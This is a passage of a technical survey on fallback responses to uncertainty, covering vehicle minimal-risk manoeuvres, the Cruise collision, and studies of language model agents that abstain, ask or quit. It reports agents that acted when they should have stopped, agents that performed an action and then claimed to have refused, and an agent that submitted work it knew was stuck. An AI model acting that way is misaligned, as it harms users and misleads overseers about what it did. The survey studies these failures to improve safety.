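Suppose one run has a 90% chance of failing, but intervening rescues only 5% of such failures and turns 20% of successes into failures. Intervening therefore raises the chance of success by 0.045 − 0.020, or 2.5 percentage points. Another run has only a 40% chance of failing, but intervening rescues half of the failures and turns 10% of the successes into failures, for a gain of 0.20 − 0.06, or 14 points. A gate based only on the chance of failure would select the first run for intervention.

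Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor, VoS (for "value of steering"), to predict the measured benefit at each step from all 14 scores. When it intervenes, it gives the advice based on past failures. A harm budget sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of successful training runs, between 5% and 30%, would trigger an intervention. This resembles the calibration step in conformal prediction, but without a formal guarantee for new runs. VoS can intervene during a run, or roll a finished run back to the chosen step before anyone accepts the result. The table gives the final scores in percent.

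| Task and agent | No intervention | VoS, rolling back | VoS, during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

The scores rose in all 12 comparisons, by 7.8 points on average. The two large gains for Qwen on ALFWorld raise this average, and the median gain is 5.1 points. VoS also beat the strongest of five earlier uncertainty-based methods in 11 comparisons. Some of the improvement may come from running part of the task again, but VoS was still the best method in 10 comparisons after Li and colleagues subtracted that effect.

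Removing the harm budget reduced the gain in nine of the 12 comparisons, and intervening in every run lowered Qwen's AppWorld score by 9.9 points. Training the monitor on measured benefit helped too. When Li and colleagues trained the same monitor to predict failure instead, Gemma's AppWorld score with rollback was 69.3, barely above the 69.0 without intervention. During the run, the difference between the failure-trained monitor and VoS was much smaller, with scores of 72.5 and 73.6.

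Training such a monitor takes a lot of compute, because it requires a new set of continuations for each agent, task and intervention. The monitor also needs the agent's token probabilities. Stated confidence was a poor substitute for these, since Gemma reported 100% confidence at 86% of its steps.

Driving engineers face the same problem with less opportunity to measure it. The trigger that Antonante and colleagues designed estimates the danger of continuing with the plan, but not the danger of the safety manoeuvre. They could replay a scene in a simulator with and without the manoeuvre, but in real traffic they could observe only one of the two outcomes.

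## Fallback actions in driving: handover, minimal-risk manoeuvres and requests for confirmation

A car that stops driving normally still needs a fallback action, and at 50 km/h it travels 14 metres every second while carrying it out. Fallbacks range in severity from slowing down and keeping more distance to braking as hard as the tyres allow. Each one depends on equipment or people that the original problem may also have affected.

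| Action | What must still work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and keep more distance | The brakes, and enough perception to follow the lane | The car has not detected the hazard |
| Ask a remote person to confirm | The cameras, the data link, a free assistant and a safe place to wait | Nobody replies, or the video does not show the problem |
| Demand that the driver take over | An alert driver, and a system that can keep driving meanwhile | The driver does not respond in time |
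| Pull over | Steering, and perception ahead, beside and behind | The car moves into something it has missed |
| Stop in lane | The brakes and a rough idea of where the lane runs | Another vehicle hits the stationary car |
| Brake hard | The brakes, grip on the road and a correct detection | The detection is false, or the driver behind cannot stop |

The order is only approximate. A car is usually safer on the hard shoulder than stopped in a traffic lane, but it needs more of its perception system working to get there. A car whose cameras have failed can probably still brake in its lane, but it may be unable to find the shoulder or check that it is clear.

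A request for confirmation works only where the car can wait. At a dark traffic light, a Waymo taxi has already stopped, so a slow answer mainly takes up time and road space. On a motorway, a car travelling at 108 km/h would cover 300 metres while waiting ten seconds for a reply, and would need another fallback ready in case no reply came.

Hard braking moves some of the risk to the vehicle behind. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h, one second (13.9 metres) apart, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by 9 metres and the cars don't touch. If the front car also brakes at 8 m/s², the second driver would need a gap of nearly 21 metres to stop in time, so the second car hits the first. Hard braking is therefore a poor response to general doubt, though it makes sense when there is a real pedestrian ahead.

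### The sequence in UN Regulation No. 157

The clearest legal sequence is in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These level 3 systems drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The rules distinguish planned events, which the system knows about in advance, from unplanned ones, which it doesn't. A motorway exit is a planned event. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The sequence then runs as follows:

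1. The system issues a transition demand. For a planned event, it must do so early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event or a failure, it must do so on detection.
2. The system keeps driving. It may slow down but must not stop the car unless the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the road.
3. If the driver has not responded after 4 seconds at most, the warning becomes stronger and includes a physical signal such as vibration.
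4. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the transition demand. In a severe failure, it may start at once.
5. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for very short periods to alert the driver, or in a severe failure.
6. The system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on, and the car must not move again without manual input. The driver can't reactivate the system until the next time the engine starts.

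At a constant 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds that the law gives the driver to take over, and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². The transition demand for a motorway exit must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit, unless the car slows down earlier. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 200 metres. Drivers' actual takeover times may differ from the legal ten seconds.

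These figures come from the series of amendments that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) summarises a later change, which concerns lane changes and what happens when the engine restarts, not the times and deceleration limits above.

This sequence is too slow to deal with a load that falls from a lorry 100 metres ahead. To stop from 130 km/h in that distance, the car must decelerate at 6.5 m/s² or more, even if it starts braking immediately. The United Nations text has a separate emergency manoeuvre for collisions that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. The car may then use its full braking power or swerve. Afterwards the system keeps operating and can drive off again by itself, which it may not do after a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

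Under the rules, a car performing a minimal-risk manoeuvre should stop wherever reduces risk most in the circumstances, such as on the hard shoulder, in the slowest lane or in its own lane. Only systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre may operate above 60 km/h. They must normally wait 3 seconds after the manoeuvre begins before changing lanes, but may do so sooner in some cases, such as when the shoulder is about to end.

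If the car detects no vehicle approaching in the target lane, the lane-change rules also require its software to assume that one is coming from just beyond the range of its rear sensors. In an ordinary lane, the assumed speed is 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. On the hard shoulder, it is at most 80 km/h.

Suppose a car is moving at a steady 60 km/h where the limit is 130 km/h, and the imagined driver behind it starts to brake after 0.4 seconds. Under the formula's other limits, the car must be able to see about 124 metres behind it to enter a slower lane, but only about 15 metres to enter the hard shoulder. The formula uses a worst-case assumption instead of a confidence score. It still protects the other driver if the detector misses a vehicle beyond the required distance, but not if it misses a closer one.

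### Events as triggers, and the estimates behind them

The triggers in this sequence are events, failures and departures from the conditions in which the system may operate, not numerical uncertainty scores. The manufacturer must declare which types of situation lead to a transition demand, and inspectors assess that declaration.

But the car still has to recognise the event, such as the faded lane lines in SAE International's example. If its detector gives a 55% probability that there is a line on the left, a threshold in the manufacturer's software determines whether the marking counts as missing. The regulation doesn't set that threshold, so a rule that mentions only events can still depend on an uncertainty gate. If the detector is 95% confident in a line that is really a crack in the road, the legal trigger exists but the car doesn't detect it.

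The rules are more exact about uncertainty over whether the driver is available. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. It also issues one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second. Even these rules use numbers of signs and lengths of time rather than a minimum probability that the driver is awake.

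European rules for automated parking also let cars avoid needless stops. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. When the system recognises misuse or damage to the car, it must go directly to a minimal-risk condition. When a temporary positioning error makes the car appear to have left its permitted area, the car may continue its trip if the system then confirms that it is still inside. The regulation doesn't specify how long a "temporary" error may last, so the manufacturer has to decide how many uncertain position readings to tolerate.

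### The new global rules

The rules the United Nations forum approved in June 2026 come in two legal forms, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. One is a global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the session reports, records its adoption on 24 June by a consensus vote that included China, the European Union, Japan and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Adoption does not immediately make the regulation binding on cars. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each signatory is expected to start bringing all or part of the text into its own law, or to explain in writing why it can't.

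The other form is draft UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts prescribe behaviour less exactly than Regulation No. 157 but cover many more kinds of vehicle and road. The manufacturer must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the expert group explained that the drafts rely more on this case, safety management and in-service monitoring than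 on strict pass-or-fail tests.

For fallback, the system must manage the boundaries of its operational design domain and reach a minimal-risk condition when necessary. The new texts, which call this a "mitigated risk condition", specify when the car needs one but not how to reach it or where to stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance in which the car ends fully stopped with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in May 2026 experts proposed a deceleration of 4 m/s² for this fallback in one of the annex tables, the same figure as in Regulation No. 157.

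Manufacturers also have to show that they have tested their fallbacks. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by the testing software company Foretellix, quotes the requirement to include scenarios in which the system has to start a fallback response. The tests must cover both typical conditions and those at the edges of the domain. A manufacturer could meet these requirements with a calibrated uncertainty score, a list of fixed conditions or both.

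An April 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, removed an explanation of how fallback would differ between two classes of automated vehicle, because the experts had not fully explored the question.

### Choosing where to stop

BSI Flex 1888, from the British standards body, makes the stopping place depend on both the trigger and the location. In the two BSI examples above, the car on the fast road has only a minor fault and can still sense its surroundings well enough to reach the hard shoulder. Stopping at once is safer for the slow shuttle because it has lost its forward scanner.

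Choosing a fallback is difficult when neither driving on nor stopping is safe. For example, a car that loses its forward sensors in the middle lane of a motorway may have to brake gently while using its side and rear sensors to move towards the shoulder. A car with only one prewritten response, such as "always stop in lane", will handle this badly even if its uncertainty estimate is perfect.

China's new national standard makes part of this idea law. It applies to level 3 and level 4 systems and takes effect for new vehicle types on 1 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the driver of a level 3 car does not respond, the car should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it should at least stop within its lane. For level 4, the choice between a safe area, the roadside and the current lane also depends on how severe the failure is.

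To follow such a rule, the car's software must determine which manoeuvres the car can still perform. When a radar breaks, it sends a fault signal, and the software can look up which manoeuvres no longer have enough sensor coverage. This is harder to determine when perception is uncertain. A high novelty score may mean that the camera image is unusual, but the software can't tell from the score whether the car can still recognise a parked motorcycle on the shoulder.

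### A cautious driving state

Uncertainty often doesn't justify a stop. The car can instead continue in a cautious driving state, with a lower speed and larger gaps, until conditions improve or a stronger fallback becomes necessary. Regulation No. 157 similarly requires the system to reduce its maximum speed when weather or the state of its sensors shortens the distance at which it can reliably recognise objects. The system must also be able to stop for a stationary vehicle from any speed up to that maximum.

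If *d* is the distance at which the car can reliably see an obstacle, *t* the delay before it brakes and *a* its deceleration, its speed *v* must satisfy

*vt* + *v*<sup>2</sup> / (2*a*) ≤ *d*

With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car that can see 75 metres ahead can travel at up to 90 km/h and still stop within that distance. If fog reduces the visible distance, *d*, to 30 metres, the limit falls to 54 km/h. The calculation needs a good estimate of *d*. If the car travels at 90 km/h because it estimates *d* as 75 metres when it is really 30, it will reach an obstacle 30 metres ahead at about 76 km/h.

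Engineers also have to decide when a car that has slowed down should return to normal speed. If it slows down whenever its uncertainty score passes 0.3 and speeds up as soon as the score drops below 0.3, small fluctuations around that threshold will make it brake and accelerate repeatedly. One remedy is to let the car speed up only after the score has stayed below a lower threshold for some time, say below 0.2 for five seconds.

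### Keeping a backup manoeuvre ready

A fallback is useful only if the car can still carry it out when the alarm comes. A car that enters a narrow gap between two lorries may no longer be able to brake or change lanes safely. Planners can avoid this by computing a safe way out before the car enters the gap.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*, attach a fail-safe path to every plan. The software first calculates all the positions that nearby road users could reach while obeying traffic rules. It then checks the next short stretch of the intended path and a fail-safe path that leads from the end of that stretch to a safe state. If both stay clear of the possible positions, the car proceeds and the software repeats the check for the next stretch. If the check fails, the car follows the last verified fail-safe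 path.

The car therefore doesn't have to plan an escape manoeuvre while something is going wrong. The guarantee covers only road users who obey the assumed rules and whom the perception system has detected, so it doesn't cover an undetected pedestrian behind a van unless the software treats the hidden area as occupied.

Planning for a backup can also change the normal path. In *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019), Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes had a research car take a left turn that might be icy. The controller planned one path for a dry road and another for ice. Both had to begin with the same control input, because the car would not know until later whether the road was icy. The car approached the turn more conservatively than it did with an ordinary controller, and the consequences were much milder when there was ice.

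Neither method specifies what the backup manoeuvre depends on. If the car needs its cameras to follow the escape path, a camera failure can trigger the fallback and disable it at the same time. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, whose calibration method came up earlier, describes a controller that allows only actions that preserve a fallback plan which doesn't rely on the monitored perception system. In a car, that plan might be a short stop that uses wheel speeds and the last trustworthy view of the road. Such a stop becomes less reliable with every metre, so the controller has to limit the car's speed beforehand to keep the stopping distance short.

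### Language models that choose the fallback

Prewritten fallbacks work for situations engineers have thought of. Language models may help with others, because they contain general knowledge about what objects are and how they behave. Their main drawback is response time. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with a fast stage and a slow stage. In the fast stage, a small language model converts a description of the current scene into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The software computes a novelty score from how much this embedding differs from the closest embedding from ordinary operation, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

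After an alarm, a larger model decides whether the unusual object matters and, if so, which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the motion planner follows a path that keeps every fallback on the list reachable for as long as the larger model might take to respond. If a fallback is about to become unreachable, the robot must slow down or change course before the model has decided whether that fallback is needed.

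Although the fast stage used much smaller models, it detected anomalies better than a leading GPT model of the time did when asked to reason about each scene. Sinha and colleagues tested the complete method on drones and simulated cars. The larger model could select only from a prepared list, and its choice could still be wrong.

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) do the slow reasoning before a monitor detects a problem. During normal operation, a model that can interpret images occasionally identifies possible failures and places where the robot could retreat. When the monitor triggers, a fast planner finds a path to one of these places that avoids areas made dangerous by what is in or around them, such as the ground beneath a worker on a ladder. The robot therefore doesn't need a fixed list of fallbacks. The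 method classified dangerous situations more accurately than querying a slow reasoning model in real time, and it improved safety and planning in simulation and on a real drone.

The approach still depends on perception. A model that suggests "stop beside the kerb" relies on the kerb being visible in the image and the space next to it actually being empty. Drones also have different options from cars, since a drone that lands on a clear roof has no traffic approaching from behind.

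### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, published this account in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had described the same sequence when it suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023.

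The pull-over was a fallback that worked as programmed but relied on wrong information. Cruise explained in its recall notice to the US regulator that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car was therefore following its programmed response to a side collision, which was to get out of traffic, when it should have stayed where it was because it had run someone over.

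Exponent found that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible to a left-side camera. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track her as a person. The car could have driven up to 30 metres during the manoeuvre, but a simple fault check stopped it sooner when it detected an imbalance between the wheels, which her body had caused.

Exponent also judged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The impact and the missing pedestrian are reason enough to get out and look, even if the driver doesn't know exactly what happened.

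Stopping was a sound fallback here, and the harm after the first impact came from pulling over as if the roadside were a better place to stop. The roadside often is better when a sensor has failed on an otherwise clear road, but not when the car has not identified what is touching it. The car can stay still using only its brakes, but before pulling over it must establish that the space around and beneath it is free.

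Suppose that staying in the lane carries a one in 10,000 chance that another vehicle will hit the car and injure someone as badly as pulling over would injure a trapped person. Under the earlier cost rule, pulling over then reduces the expected harm only if the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 10,000. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her could not justify an estimate anywhere near that low. A low uncertainty score for "side collision" would not have justified the movement either, unless the score was reliable in this kind of rare event.

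Engineers have little data on rare events for checking such a score. Cruise estimated that, without a software change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after a similar crash. Keeping a car still after any collision until a remote assistant has checked would be more cautious, but it would also leave cars blocking traffic after minor scrapes and would depend on the assistant seeing what the car had missed.

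Regulation No. 157 requires a system to respond, for example by stopping, to a collision that a careful human driver would notice, and to issue a transition demand. The regulation did not apply to Cruise's driverless taxis. Even under such a rule, the car must first recognise the collision, and mistaking the type of collision can still lead to the wrong response.

A bad fallback may also be hard to find in official records. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the new global rules require manufacturers to report when a system fails to reach a minimal-risk condition that it needed. They don't have to report under that heading when the system stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way. A pull-over like Cruise's would presumably come to light because of the injury, but one that narrowly missed a cyclist might not.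 The US organisation Consumer Reports (2026) wants crash reports to state whether the car had left its operational design domain, issued a transition demand, started to move to a minimal-risk condition or used remote assistance. It also wants companies to report the distance driven, which is needed to work out how often these fallbacks go wrong.

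## Fallback actions in language model agents: abstaining, asking, escalating and pausing

A language model agent can usually wait longer than a car, because it doesn't keep moving while it waits for a reply. But waiting doesn't undo its earlier actions. If it has already unlocked the door for the wrong Alice, the door stays unlocked. An agent's fallbacks therefore differ in how they affect the task and in whether they give the agent information it lacked.

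| Action | Effect on the task | Uncertainty it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | The agent never starts | None |
| Ask a question | The task waits for the user | What the user wants |
| Gather more evidence | The agent runs a search or a check, then continues | Facts the model doesn't know, or the current state of a system |
| Block one tool call | Only that call stops | None, but it leaves time for another action |
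| Hand over to a stronger model | Another model continues the work | What the first model has not learned |
| Hand over to a human | A person decides or finishes the job | What the user wants, and whether anyone has approved the action |
| Pause with state saved | The task stops and can resume later | None until someone supplies new information |
| Undo | The agent reverses its earlier changes | None |
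| Quit | The task ends, and earlier changes stay | None |

Declining, pausing, undoing and quitting can limit harm, but they leave the agent as uncertain as before. A search might reduce the uncertainty by showing that one of the three Alices has left the company, but the agent would still have to ask which of the other two the user meant.

### Matching the action to what is missing

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) bases the choice of fallback on what the next tool call still needs. If the request leaves out an input, such as which Alice the user means, the agent should ask for that input. If the agent has restarted a server but can't tell whether the server is running again, it should run a limited check, and hand over to a human if it still can't tell. In the paper's tests, the software checked up to five times, half a second apart.

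An agent asked to pay an employee a $5,000 bonus may know every detail of the payment and still lack permission to make it. Gathering more evidence will not give it that permission, so it should state the action and its consequences, then wait for explicit approval.

Questions also differ in how much they can resolve. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that chooses questions by expected information gain, which is the average drop in entropy that the answer would bring:

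Gain = *H*(*y*) − E[*H*(*y* | answer)]

With three equally likely Alices, the entropy is 1.58 bits. "Do you mean the Alice in sales?" has a one in three chance of identifying the right Alice and otherwise leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of entropy, so its expected gain is 1.58 − ⅔ × 1 = 0.92 bits. If all three work in different departments, "Which department is she in?" gains the full 1.58 bits, provided the user knows the answer.

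### Telling agents when to quit

Bonagiri and colleagues tested quitting, the simplest of these actions to add. They used ToolEmu, which contains 144 tasks and 36 sets of tools for things like banking, medical records and smart locks. A language model simulates the tools, so an agent can drain a bank account without moving real money. Every task leaves out something that matters for safety, and the simulator steers events towards situations where a careless agent will do damage.

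The study compared three prompts on 12 models. The first was a standard agent prompt with no option to quit. The second gave the agent the option to quit at any time. The third required the agent to quit in certain situations, for example if it needed more information to act safely, but to keep going if a safe action could supply that information. A researcher who had never heard of ToolEmu wrote the third prompt, so its wording could not have been fitted to the test.

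In one task, the agent is told to withdraw the user's entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the standard prompt, the agent assumed that the first was the main one and sent the money. With the second prompt, it recognised the ambiguity but still sent the money. With the third, it quit and asked the user which address to use.

Another language model, Qwen3-32B, graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The last two columns are for the prompt that specified when to quit.

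| Model | Safety, no quit option | Safety, option mentioned | Safety, told when to quit | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.14 | +0.06 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |
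| Average of all 12 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.18 | −0.03 | 25% |

Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that quitting improves safety with almost no loss of helpfulness. The average loss is small partly because it includes open models that hardly ever quit, and so could lose little helpfulness by quitting. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by 0.10. GPT-4o's helpfulness score fell by about a quarter.

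The choice of tasks also biases the results in favour of quitting. Every task leaves something out, so the study can't measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon a clear request.

### Stopping before the damage

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent scores only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

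Liu and colleagues ran 17 models on the benchmark's 263 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. Gemini was right more often on tasks it should have done (90.5%, against 76.5% for Claude), while Claude was right more often on tasks it should not have done (79.0%, against 65.4% for Gemini). Agents did fairly well when they lacked a suitable tool (67% on average) and badly when sources contradicted each other (28%).

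The models were no more careful when an action would change something. On tasks that called for abstention, they got 58.5% right when the job was to send, delete or pay, and 61.8% right when the job was only to write a report. This suggests that the models don't adjust well to the stakes by themselves, so an operator who wants a stricter gate for payments probably has to build one.

On tasks where agents should have held back, they did so and explained why in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7% they went ahead with the action. In another 17.8% they did no harm but never told the user that they had stopped, and in 2.6% they carried out the action and then claimed to have refused. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the problem became apparent only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the relevant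 information.

Luo, Wen and Wang (2026) studied the timing of such stops in *Agentic Abstention*. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the study adapted an online shop, a set of command-line tasks and questions from *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of questions that models should decline to answer. Some of the adapted tasks are impossible because of the instruction, which may be vague or rest on a false premise, and others because of the environment, for example when the shop doesn't stock the item. The study measures both whether agents stop and how quickly. An agent that gives up after forty searches wastes more money than one that gives up after two, and has more chances to buy the wrong item.

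### Blocking a single function call

A filter outside the model can block a single doubtful call without stopping the rest of the task. In *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the same function call two to five times. A small classifier then estimates uncertainty from how much the versions differ, and if it is too high, the software replaces the call with "I don't know". No call runs until the filter has approved it, so the repetition has no side effects.

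Broecker and colleagues average scores of 1 for a right call, −1 for a wrong call and 0 for an abstention. Blocking a call therefore raises the expected score only if the call has less than a 50% chance of being right. That threshold is far too lenient for unlocking doors. They note that users can change the penalty. If a wrong call scored −9, the break-even point would be 90%, by the same reasoning as in the earlier cost rule.

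They tested three small models with three to four billion parameters. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average score across eight sets of test questions was 0.36 without the filter. It rose to 0.43 when the classifier used only the text of the calls, and to 0.48 when it also used the token probabilities. Adding the model's internal values left the score at 0.48, so an operator whose provider discloses token probabilities would lose little by not having the internal values.

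Four of the eight sets share their functions and expected answers with the examples that trained the classifier, so results on those sets could overstate how well the filter works. However, on APIGen, a separate set of 10,000 examples, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.54, one of the largest gains. Like other methods based on agreement, the filter can still miss a mistake that the model repeats every time.

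Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian block tool calls without estimating the model's confidence. Software between the agent and its tools checks that every required field is present and that the system is in the expected state. A separate model checks the conversation for the user's approval of the action. They tested this on seven models in simulated personnel and server administration, with 120 scenarios in which the agent should not proceed. The agents did not proceed in 51% to 80% of these scenarios by default and in 88% to 91% with the checks. The default prompt included an instruction to work efficiently and not delay, so part of the improvement may come from removing that instruction.

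### Whether coding agents ask

Coding agents often get incomplete instructions, and many products already give them a way to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks, half database queries and half changes to real software, and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. A simulated human supplied a missing piece whenever the agent asked about it, and the agent could not pass a task without every piece. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

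| Model | Queries, everything supplied | Queries, agent must ask | Software, everything supplied | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

These drops overstate how poor the agents' judgement was, because the agents had to find every gap. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps in the query tasks. If it found each gap independently at that rate, it would find all the gaps in a four-gap task only 14% of the time on a single attempt. But only 54% of its questions concerned a real gap, and on the software tasks only 26% did. The GPT models failed mostly by not asking, and found 14% to 27% of the gaps.

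In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as problems of alignment with the task, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A better uncertainty estimate would not have helped in those cases, because Claude did not act on what it had already recognised.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, found a similar tendency to act when no action was needed. They gave agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. Five recent models still proposed unwanted code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Agents did better when the instructions presented leaving the code unchanged as a way to succeed.

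Newer models are good at using answers when told to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client, with no set limit, and then had to build the software alone. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every test on 67% of the tasks.

For two cheaper models, the study also measured how much asking questions helped. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without talking to the client, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking therefore closed between half and two thirds of the gap caused by missing information. Some of the remaining gap came from misunderstanding. When the nine models tested had to describe requirements that the client had fully explained, they got 3% to 6%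 of them wrong. Since the prompt required the agents to clarify important details, these results don't show whether they would have asked unprompted.

The two benchmarks also provide evidence about when to ask. In the real client conversations behind SWE-Clar, 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. That favours asking early, before the agent builds on a wrong assumption. But when Trinh and colleagues stopped Claude from looking at the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent should probably read everything it safely can, then ask its questions together before making changes.

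Models can also be trained to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant one, and added a bonus for covering more of the gaps. Without the bonus, asking a question raised the expected reward only if the question had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also helped on software tasks.

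### Reasoning training and abstention

AbstentionBench found in 2025 that models with extra training in reasoning were worse at abstaining than the versions they came from, even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared six pairs of open models, with one model in each pair given extra training in reasoning. The researchers used questions such as school mathematics problems with one necessary number removed, and warned the models that something might be missing. The reasoning versions again did worse at abstaining relative to answering. They also did worse than 83 human participants, who spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

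The reasoning models had usually identified that information was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, but they kept reasoning, which could lead them to answer anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained four small models with a reward that penalised further reasoning after they had determined whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions.

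So the harm seems to come from what the training rewards, and newer training may avoid it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to abstain better than smaller ones. In AgentAbstain, successive Claude models improved at abstaining by 13 percentage points and successive Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became more capable of acting but worse at abstaining. The experiments on reasoning training used single questions without tools, so they provide little direct evidence about an agent 30 steps into a task.

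### Whether an agent has a minimal-risk condition

A car's minimal-risk condition is a stable stop, which engineers can describe before the trip begins. A language model agent has no single equivalent. An agent that has only read files can stop at any point, but one that is changing records may pass through states where stopping does more damage than continuing.

Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's orders to a new database table with a different date format. It plans to copy the old table to a file, delete it from the database, create the new table and write the converted orders into it. Just after the deletion, its uncertainty gate triggers because it isn't sure whether "03/04" means 3 April or 4 March. It estimates that its reading has a 90% chance of being right.

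Without the table, the shop can't take orders and loses 100 a minute. Finishing takes 10 minutes, and repairing wrong dates afterwards would cost 5,000. Restoring the old table from the file takes 20 minutes.

| Action | Time without a table | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | 10 minutes | 1,000 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 1,500 |
| Restore the old table | 20 minutes | 2,000 |
| Pause for an hour until someone answers, then finish | 70 minutes | 7,000 |

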